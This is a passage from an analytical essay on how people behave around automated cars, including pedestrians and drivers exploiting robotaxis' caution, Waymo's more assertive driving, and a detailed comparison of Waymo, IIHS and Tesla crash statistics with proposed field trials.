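Each side does best by going if the other yields, and by yielding if the other goes. If the car is certain to yield, only the left-hand column matters. Crossing earns the pedestrian 1 and waiting earns 0, so the pedestrian always does best by crossing.

There is some chance, q, that a human driver won't stop. Crossing is worth (1 − q) − 1,000q on average and waiting is worth −q, so crossing is better only when q is below 1 in 1,000. The pedestrian should therefore wait if one human driver in 200 is drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop, but should cross if the car is automated and fails to stop only once in 100,000 times.

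Millard-Ball argued that people on foot now give way even where they have priority, because they can't rule out a bad driver. Around automated cars they could cross at will, as long as the cars had room to brake. He expected this to slow automated cars down in dense city centres and to encourage walking and cycling. Cities might welcome the change, or they might put up fences and enforce the laws on crossing more strictly. He also suggested that automated cars could cut in front of one another, because the other car would brake.

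The argument depends on people knowing which cars are automated, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* also points out. With the figures above, a pedestrian who couldn't tell which cars were automated should step out only once about 80% of cars were. Waymo's roof sensors make its cars easy to recognise, which removes much of the protection this uncertainty would give them. Tesla's robotaxi service began with cars that look much like the ones it sells to the public, so people may find them harder to exploit.

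Drivers need less certainty than pedestrians that the other car will give way. If a low-speed collision counts as a loss of 10 instead of 1,000 for the driver who pushes in, pushing in is worthwhile whenever the chance that the other car won't make room is below one in ten. But the game leaves out courtesy, fear and the law, all of which stop people from taking every advantage they could.

### Do people bully robotaxis?

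The Dutch field test gives some of the best evidence that people would take advantage of an automated car. Each participant waited at the roadside as the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered a hand to mark the last moment at which he would still have pulled out in front of it. The men accepted significantly smaller gaps when the car was labelled self-driving, although the same person drove it in the same way with or without the label. They also pulled back in closer to the labelled car after overtaking it.

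Participants' beliefs about the car also mattered. Partway through, the researchers told some participants that it drove very safely and predicted other people accurately. This group's average gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. The average barely changed, from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds, in a group that read a warning about the car's limits. The groups were small and already differed before they read anything. Soni and colleagues review a German simulator study by Trende and colleagues (2019) in which 17 drivers under time pressure were also more likely to pull out in front of an automated car than a human-driven one.

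Lowering a hand is much easier than pulling out, and the 18 participants were all men, most with advanced degrees, so they don't represent Dutch drivers. Still, the label was the main difference between the runs, so this test isolates the effect of recognition better than Waymo's road data can.

Drivers can also accept shorter gaps without meaning to exploit the automated car. If the car reliably sees other people and brakes smoothly, pulling out in front of it may be less dangerous than pulling out in front of a stranger who could be looking at a phone. A driver who accepts a smaller gap for that reason has judged the risk correctly and isn't bullying anyone, though the car still has to brake. Making the car less accommodating might discourage exploitation, but it would endanger drivers who relied on its caution.

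People have deliberately exploited robotaxis' caution. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised them by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This shows how easily someone can stop such a car, but protests are poor evidence about everyday driving. The cut-in data are more relevant, and they suggest that drivers accept moderately shorter gaps when cutting in front of automated cars, not that they generally try to force those cars to yield.

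### Waymo's more assertive cars

A company can respond by making its cars less willing to give way. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company needed to do this to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic, because overly passive cars become disruptive. He gave the example of a delivery lorry blocking the lane. A human driver would cross the double yellow line to get round it, and Waymo's cars now do so too.

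Ludwick's reason was disruption to traffic, not bullying. The two are related, since a car that waits for every gap to open delays the people behind it whether or not anyone is exploiting it. Assertiveness would also change the game of chicken, but only within limits, because a car can't credibly threaten to hit someone. It can still take its turn promptly when it has priority and the other person has time to stop.

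Some passengers welcomed the change. One woman had avoided taking Waymo to the city centre because its cars got stuck behind double-parked vehicles. After the change she began taking it there, though she said the cars sometimes passed other vehicles closely enough to alarm her.

Other people complained. A pedestrian said a car began to accelerate as soon as he cleared its front bumper. A driver saw two Waymo cars change lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so. In San Bruno, police stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not ticket it because California law at the time did not allow them to cite a car without a driver. Bindley also heard a second-hand account of a rolling stop, and Waymo replied that its cars are designed to stop fully.

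These anecdotes don't show how often such things happened, or which of them the new programming caused. The U-turn may have been a failure to read a sign. The pedestrian's complaint is more closely connected with assertiveness. The car may have predicted correctly that he was out of its path, but he couldn't tell that it had detected him. When the car saves a second this way, pedestrians also learn to trust it less, which may discourage them from taking advantage of it but also make them uneasy on a crossing where they have priority.

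### Picking up the car's habits

People might also copy automated cars. De Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij (2022), in *Social contagion when driving among automated vehicles*, put volunteers in simulated traffic where none, half or all of the other cars were automated. The automated cars kept a headway of 0.5 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the simulated human drivers, and moved off from traffic lights almost instantly. The volunteers couldn't recognise the automated cars by sight.

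The volunteers' median headway fell from 2.09 seconds to 1.70 and then 1.35 as the share of automated cars rose. They also reacted faster to a green light when automated cars were waiting in the next lane. People can't brake as quickly as software, so copying the automated cars' short gaps could be dangerous. But 15 of the 32 volunteers felt too sick to finish, and the automated cars' steadier speeds may have made closer following feel comfortable even if the volunteers weren't copying them.

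In *Automatic cars as role models for human drivers?*, Walter found evidence against simple imitation. Participants in a simulator waited at a junction for ten cars to cross, then drove on. They kept larger distances after watching cars with either very long or very short gaps between them. Perhaps the short gaps looked dangerous from the roadside, while the volunteers in the other experiment were moving with the traffic and adjusted to it without thinking.

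Today's robotaxis tend to leave long gaps, so if people do copy them, traffic might become more cautious. Any such change would also affect how human drivers treat one another, and imitation learning depends on that behaviour.

### Training on traffic that keeps changing

A driving policy learns from one mix of traffic, but deploying it widely changes that mix. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction because using the model changes what it was built to predict.

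Suppose engineers make a car yield at 10 more of every 100 contested merges. Other drivers learn this and push in at 5 more. The next set of recordings includes those 5, so the retrained car yields at them too, and drivers then push in at another 2.5. The total levels off at 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or 20 more merges in every 100. If drivers instead pushed in at one more merge for each extra one where the car yielded, the total would keep rising until the car always gave way. At each stage the model might predict people accurately, so engineers wouldn't see the problem in its prediction error.

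In their cut-in study, Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least 2 metres of extra space when a car in the next lane might move in. This would make each cut-in safer, but it could also lead drivers to cut in more often.

How well training data captures people's reactions to automated cars depends on how it was collected. Waymo's scaling study used recordings of its own safety drivers, so the people around them saw a car with sensors on its roof but were reacting to human driving. Recordings from Tesla's customers show how people treat an ordinary-looking car. Recordings from a driverless fleet capture the reactions that matter most, but those reactions are to the software in use at the time. Some of Waymo's earlier recordings probably became less useful when it made its cars more assertive.

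An anchor policy, which pulls a self-taught car towards human driving, reflects how people drove when its data were recorded. If half an hour of demonstrations is enough, engineers can easily refit it whenever driving customs change. Self-play doesn't depend on old recordings, but engineers can't tell from self-play alone when real drivers have begun to treat the car differently than its simulated partners do.

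Traffic simulations have mostly ignored the possibility that people drive differently around automated cars. De Zwart and colleagues note that their project's simulations kept human behaviour constant however many automated cars were on the road. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah found only two simulation studies that gave human drivers a different way of following automated cars. Both assumed that people would leave more room, and neither had measurements to support this. One used a gap of 2.4 seconds instead of 1.8. Most of the evidence since then suggests that people leave slightly less room.

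### Measuring the same streets again

Most experiments on motorway driving cover only brief first encounters with automated cars, according to *Behavioral Reactions and Adaptations of Manual Drivers in Mixed Traffic*, the German Research Foundation's description of a simulator project that began in 2023. The project follows drivers over repeated encounters to see whether they adapt and whether they start to obey the rules more closely themselves. Real cities can provide a longer test with far more people.

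Researchers could film the same merges, crossings and junctions every few months as a robotaxi fleet grows, both in that city and in a similar one without robotaxis. They could study the early stages in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where Waymo's service is new, and later stages in Phoenix and San Francisco, which have had driverless cars for years. The cameras should belong to someone other than the robotaxi company and record every vehicle, including human drivers interacting with each other when no automated car is nearby.

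How behaviour changes would help to distinguish between the explanations. If people are exploiting the cars, gaps should shrink mainly in front of vehicles they can recognise as automated, and the effect should grow as they gain experience. If the cause is copying, human drivers should also treat one another differently. If people are reacting to novelty, the change should fade. Comparing Waymo's conspicuous cars with Tesla's less conspicuous ones on the same streets would help to show how much recognition matters, although the two also drive differently.

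Researchers would need only about 310 cut-ins of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the cut-in study, or about 1,250 of each kind to detect a difference half that size.

They would also need to know when the software changed. If gaps in front of Waymo's cars grew within weeks of an update that made the cars more assertive, while gaps elsewhere stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that drivers had been counting on the cars to yield. Companies know when they changed their software and could publish the dates without revealing how it works.

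## What the crash record shows about driving like a human

A driver following an automated car may expect it to go through a yellow light, as many human drivers would, and may run into it if it stops. People who want automated cars to drive like humans worry about such crashes. If unfamiliar driving endangers others, we would expect human drivers to hit automated cars more often than they hit each other, especially from behind.

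If the main danger on the road is human drivers who drink, text, speed or fall asleep, automated cars should crash less overall. This prediction and the previous one could both be true, because a car might never hit anyone and still be hit twice as often as the cars around it. A low crash total would therefore not settle the question about unfamiliar driving.

### Waymo's first 271 million driverless miles

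Waymo publishes the most complete figures. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In its September update, Waymo reported 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 82% fewer causing any injury. The approximate numbers behind these percentages are:

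| Crashes with... | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |

These include crashes in which someone else hit the Waymo car, regardless of fault. Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance alone can't explain the gap. Even at the top of the 95% range for a count of three, the reduction would be about 85%.

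The totals combine every software version Waymo has used, which could hide a recent decline in safety. Waymo (2026) had published the same comparison to the end of March, with 707 fewer injury crashes and the same 82% reduction. Subtracting those figures from the current totals gives a rough estimate for April to June of about 162 expected injury crashes and 28 actual ones. This is a reduction of a little over 80%, so the latest quarter looks much like the years before it.

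### How Waymo estimates what human drivers would have done

The expected figures start with police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. The company's researchers include only passenger vehicles on surface streets. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two cars involves two drivers, and both drivers' miles are in the total. On Waymo's data hub, the national figures for 2022 are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a fleet's rate with 1.9 would make it look much worse than it is.

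The researchers then adjust for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8 crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair human rate to compare it with is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8.

Drivers also fail to report many crashes. A federal agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported injury rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the serious-injury and airbag comparisons, although some of those crashes probably go unreported too.

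Differences in the human benchmark explain much of the variation between cities. Waymo's injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles.

An average driver may also be the wrong comparison. Many people drive older cars with weaker safety equipment, so researchers at the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25 million Waymo miles with those for recent models driven by people. Waymo still had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury. Professional drivers would be another useful comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers, but Waymo's part of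 the comparison covered only the roughly one million driverless miles it had reported to California's regulator. Waymo now argues that no public data on ride-hail drivers are good enough for its purposes. Because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, Waymo compares its cars with such drivers only through reference driver models.

### A count by the insurers' institute

Waymo chose this method and did the calculations itself, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published one in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the crash reports that operators of automated cars must file with NHTSA.

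These reports include many trivial events. Until the rules changed in 2025, they had to include even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers removed duplicates, crashes away from public roads and cases in which the automation was off from the 2021 to 2024 reports. They then read the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each event to the police. They counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene.

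Only 22% passed this test, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same four cities. Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

Another reader might have classified some of the reports differently. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar written test, and 26.8% of comparable reports passed. If a different reading raised Waymo's count by a quarter, its rate would be 1.6 per million, still about 60% below the human rate. The real difference may well be larger than 68%, because the human rate includes only reported crashes, and about half go unreported.

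The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The service in Austin had only begun in 2024, so a few crashes could have produced the higher rate. Waymo's own figures to June 2026, which cover 21 million miles in Austin, show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

The results for San Francisco are harder to explain. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there, but IIHS found a fairly small reduction in police-reportable crashes. The methods also differ, because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives extra weight to the districts where its cars drive most. How often people report minor crashes may also vary from city to city. The disagreement doesn't undermine the general result, but it is a good reason not to rely on a single percentage for one city.

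### Who runs into whom

Teoh and colleagues also separated rear-end crashes by whether the Waymo car was behind or in front. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The simple prediction that people will hit a car from behind more often if it drives in an unfamiliar way is therefore wrong for this fleet, even though people seem to follow Waymo's cars slightly more closely than they follow each other.

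Waymo's cars are hit from behind less often than human drivers over the same distance, but a list of crashes can easily give the opposite impression. Suppose human drivers run into the car ahead 100 times over some distance. Every such crash has one car in front and one behind, so on average they are also hit from behind 100 times. Over the same distance, Waymo's cars would hit the car ahead 9 times and be hit from behind 60 times. The Waymo car is therefore in front in 87% of its rear-end crashes, compared with 50% for human drivers.

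This helps to explain a pattern that researchers noticed early. Favarò and colleagues found that most crashes in California's reports from 2014 to 2017 were rear-end collisions in which another driver hit the automated car, usually when it was stopped or nearly stopped. Jang found a similar imbalance in more recent driverless crashes across all American operators. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, other drivers hit the automated car about eight times as often as it hit them. Such ratios show that automated cars rarely run into the car ahead, but because they don't account for mileage, they can't show whether people hit automated cars unusually often.

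Waymo's figures by crash type show where the reduction is smallest:

| Injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideswipes and similar | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |

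Rear-end crashes, whichever vehicle was in front, make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but only 17% of those expected of human drivers. Much of this difference arises because careful driving can prevent a car from hitting the one ahead but does less to prevent the driver behind from hitting it.

Unfamiliar driving may still cause some of these crashes. Smooth braking alone might have cut the 100 hits from behind to 50, and stops that surprised people might have added 10, for the same total of 60. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know what the car was doing before each crash.

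Jang offers a partial answer by comparing how often each kind of car was stationary at impact. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. In crashes where one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. Some of the stationary automated cars had probably stopped in good time to avoid a careless driver, but others may have stopped where nobody expected them to.

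In rear-end crashes, automated cars were stationary slightly less often, at 52% compared with 65%. Jang infers from this that abrupt braking isn't inflating the number of hits from behind. That conclusion seems too strong, because a car hit during a sudden stop is often still moving. The operators have braking records from the seconds before each impact, which would be much better evidence.

Airbag deployments are a rougher measure of harm to other people. Airbags deploy mainly in frontal impacts, so a driver who runs into the back of a robotaxi may set off only her own. Crashes in which airbags deployed in another vehicle but not in the Waymo car happened about 0.24 times per million miles, compared with about 0.55 for human drivers. Even if Waymo's driving confuses other drivers into some of these crashes, they happen less than half as often as they do with human drivers.

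### Where the missing crashes went

Single-vehicle crashes are the clearest test of the prediction about human faults, because there is no other driver to misread the car. Waymo reports 97% fewer single-vehicle crashes with injuries than human drivers have, and IIHS found 85% fewer police-reportable ones. These crashes are typical of people who are drunk, asleep or going too fast. Waymo designs its cars to follow the speed limit, so they drive less like the traffic around them, but their record is still far better.

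Junction crashes between vehicles already showed the largest reduction in a peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles that Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published in 2025. The analysis used the same 11 crash types as the company's current figures. An earlier paper on 7.1 million miles found an 80% reduction in injury crashes overall, close to today's 82%.

Jang's comparison supports this without using Waymo's mileage or its benchmark. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. However, a language model sorted the crash reports into types. It was right in 74% of the cases Jang could check, and the federal data offered no direct way to check its labels for turning crashes. The finding that single-vehicle crashes were rare among driverless crashes is firmer, because the model tended to put too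 many driverless crashes in that group.

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matching them by conditions. In Jang's summary, the first group was less likely to crash in most conditions but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning. Because the group included driver-assisted cars, a supervising human may have contributed to many of its crashes. Newer data from driverless cars don't support the finding on turning. The finding on low light is less settled because Waymo can't yet adjust its comparison for time of day. The figures for human mileage are annual averages.

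### What a crash count leaves out

In about half of driverless crashes, nobody is in the automated car. An empty car has no driver or passenger to injure, which makes driverless cars look safer in any comparison based on injuries. Jang found that, among crashes above the minimum severity, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones. With only occupied cars included, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

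Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This suggests that empty cars don't explain the drop in injuries. Empty cars add traffic on their way to the next passenger, but at Waymo's reported injury rate, a robotaxi would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injuries rose.

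A more serious gap is that Waymo's comparison omits crashes its cars provoke without touching anyone. If a Waymo car stops suddenly and the driver behind swerves into a cyclist, Waymo leaves the crash out, even if it has reported it to NHTSA. The company does this for consistency, since police data don't count untouched vehicles either. But provoking such crashes is one of the main ways unfamiliar driving could hurt people.

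The crash record doesn't include blocked roads. A robotaxi that stops in a narrow street and delays an ambulance could cause a death without crashing. Waymo's comparison includes collisions with its stopped cars but not the queue behind them. It also leaves out the incidents in which its cars passed stopped school buses, because those involved no collisions.

The results also apply only to certain roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Comparing the cars with people driving on similar streets partly answers this objection, but it can't show how the cars would do elsewhere. None of the five areas gets much snow. The comparison also excludes freeways, so it leaves out the closed-lane incidents that led California to bar Waymo from freeways.

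### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

No other company's record supports a similar conclusion yet. American operators have to report crashes but not mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, the one company that had supplied its driverless miles. For 2021 to 2024, the institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 for Zoox, but it can't tell which company's cars were safer without knowing how far they drove.

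Journalists have tried to work out a crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis from mileage that Tesla has announced. The robotaxis in Austin had 14 reported crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 to get one crash every 57,000 miles, and concluded that the cars crashed four to eight times as often as human drivers.

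That conclusion is weak, partly because operators must report far smaller bumps than human drivers do. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. If 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough for a reasonable person to report, as IIHS found for the industry, about three would remain. That is 3.9 per million miles, almost the same as the human rate of 4.06. The true share could be higher, because the 2025 rules removed some trivial events from the reports. The higher multiple also relies on a human rate of one crash every 500,000 miles, which seems to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles. The national figure for crashed vehicles is closer to one every 300,000 miles.

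Three crashes are too few to show that Tesla's cars match human drivers either. Human monitors were also on board, so the rate doesn't describe the software alone. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) explains that the mileage was extrapolated from company figures. Tesla had also withheld descriptions of the crashes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a robotaxi had hit something or had been hit by a bus while stopped. TechSpot notes that Waymo releases much fuller reports.

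Tesla's own claims are also hard to use. In July 2026 it announced more than 380,000 miles without monitors and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). "Notable" has no standard meaning. If it meant a police-reportable crash, human drivers at the rate IIHS found would average about 1.5 such crashes over that distance, with a one in five chance of having none.

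More recent reports are less favourable. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab, which Tesla built for robotaxi service, had eight crashes in its first two months. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the investors' newsletter Motorhead (2026) calculated from federal data that crashes of Tesla's robotaxis had risen faster than their mileage. Neither source gives a crash rate that can be fairly compared with Waymo's.

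For the Chinese fleets, the crash data is missing. Baidu's cars drive far enough in a single quarter for a useful comparison, but the American reporting order doesn't apply in China. Researchers would need a similar list of Baidu's crashes, with the same threshold for minor ones, and police data from the same Chinese cities.

### Why deaths take so long to count

Fatal crashes matter most, and they are so rare that even Waymo's mileage says little about them. Americans had about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2023. If a fleet had the same rate r, the chance of no deaths over M miles would be:

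P(no deaths) = e^(−rM)

This chance has to fall to 5% to show with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is lower. That happens when rM reaches about 3, so M = 3 / 0.0000000126, or roughly 240 million miles without a death.

Waymo has driven further than that, but no longer without a death. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. Nobody would blame the Waymo car, but a count that ignores fault has to include the death. One death raises the distance needed to about 380 million miles, and two raise it to 500 million.

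A safe fleet could also easily fail the test. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would have only a 22% chance of covering 240 million miles without a death. If the fleet were only 20% safer than human drivers, researchers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, which would take more than 50 years at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June.

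The figure of 1.26 is only a rough guide, since it includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed, not vehicles involved. Waymo has prepared a local benchmark for fatal crashes but says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to use it. For now, it combines deaths with serious injuries, which makes sense because similar crashes cause both. Simulated reconstructions, such as those of the fatal crashes in Chandler, can provide evidence sooner. But they start from crashes that human drivers had, so they can't reveal a new kind of fatal crash that only automated cars would cause.

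### Would a more human-like car have crashed less?

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars crash less than average drivers on the streets where they operate. It can't show whether driving like humans helped, because the cars learned partly from human driving but also don't drink or get tired, watch every direction, and are built to keep to the speed limit. Copying people may have prevented some crashes by making the cars easier to anticipate, or caused some by teaching them bad habits. Comparing Waymo with Tesla wouldn't separate these effects, because their cars also differ in sensors, software and the streets they drive on.

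A better comparison would keep the car the same and change only how it drives. One company could prepare two versions of its planner that had passed the same safety checks. One version would time its braking, yielding and creeping forward as local drivers do, while the other would set its own timing. Each morning, a computer would randomly assign a version to each car, so that both versions drove the same streets in the same weather among people who didn't know which was which.

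A trial that counted only crashes would take too long. Waymo's cars have had about one rear-end injury crash every 3 million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% difference, each version would need to drive about 680 million miles, and the whole fleet, at 4 million miles a week, would take more than six years to cover both. Near misses are much more common. If drivers behind the cars had to brake hard once every 1,000 miles, about 220,000 miles with each version would be enough, although the trial should run for some weeks to cover different kinds of traffic. The researchers would also have to check that hard braking is correlated with crashes, since a driver who brakes hard has usually avoided one.

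A third version should slow down earlier and more gently than people do. If drivers behind it braked hard less often than they did behind the human-timed version, that would suggest they need a predictable car, even if no human would drive that way. If the human-timed version did best, familiarity itself would be valuable. Companies already release new software in stages, so as a simpler first step they could publish mileage and crashes for each version.
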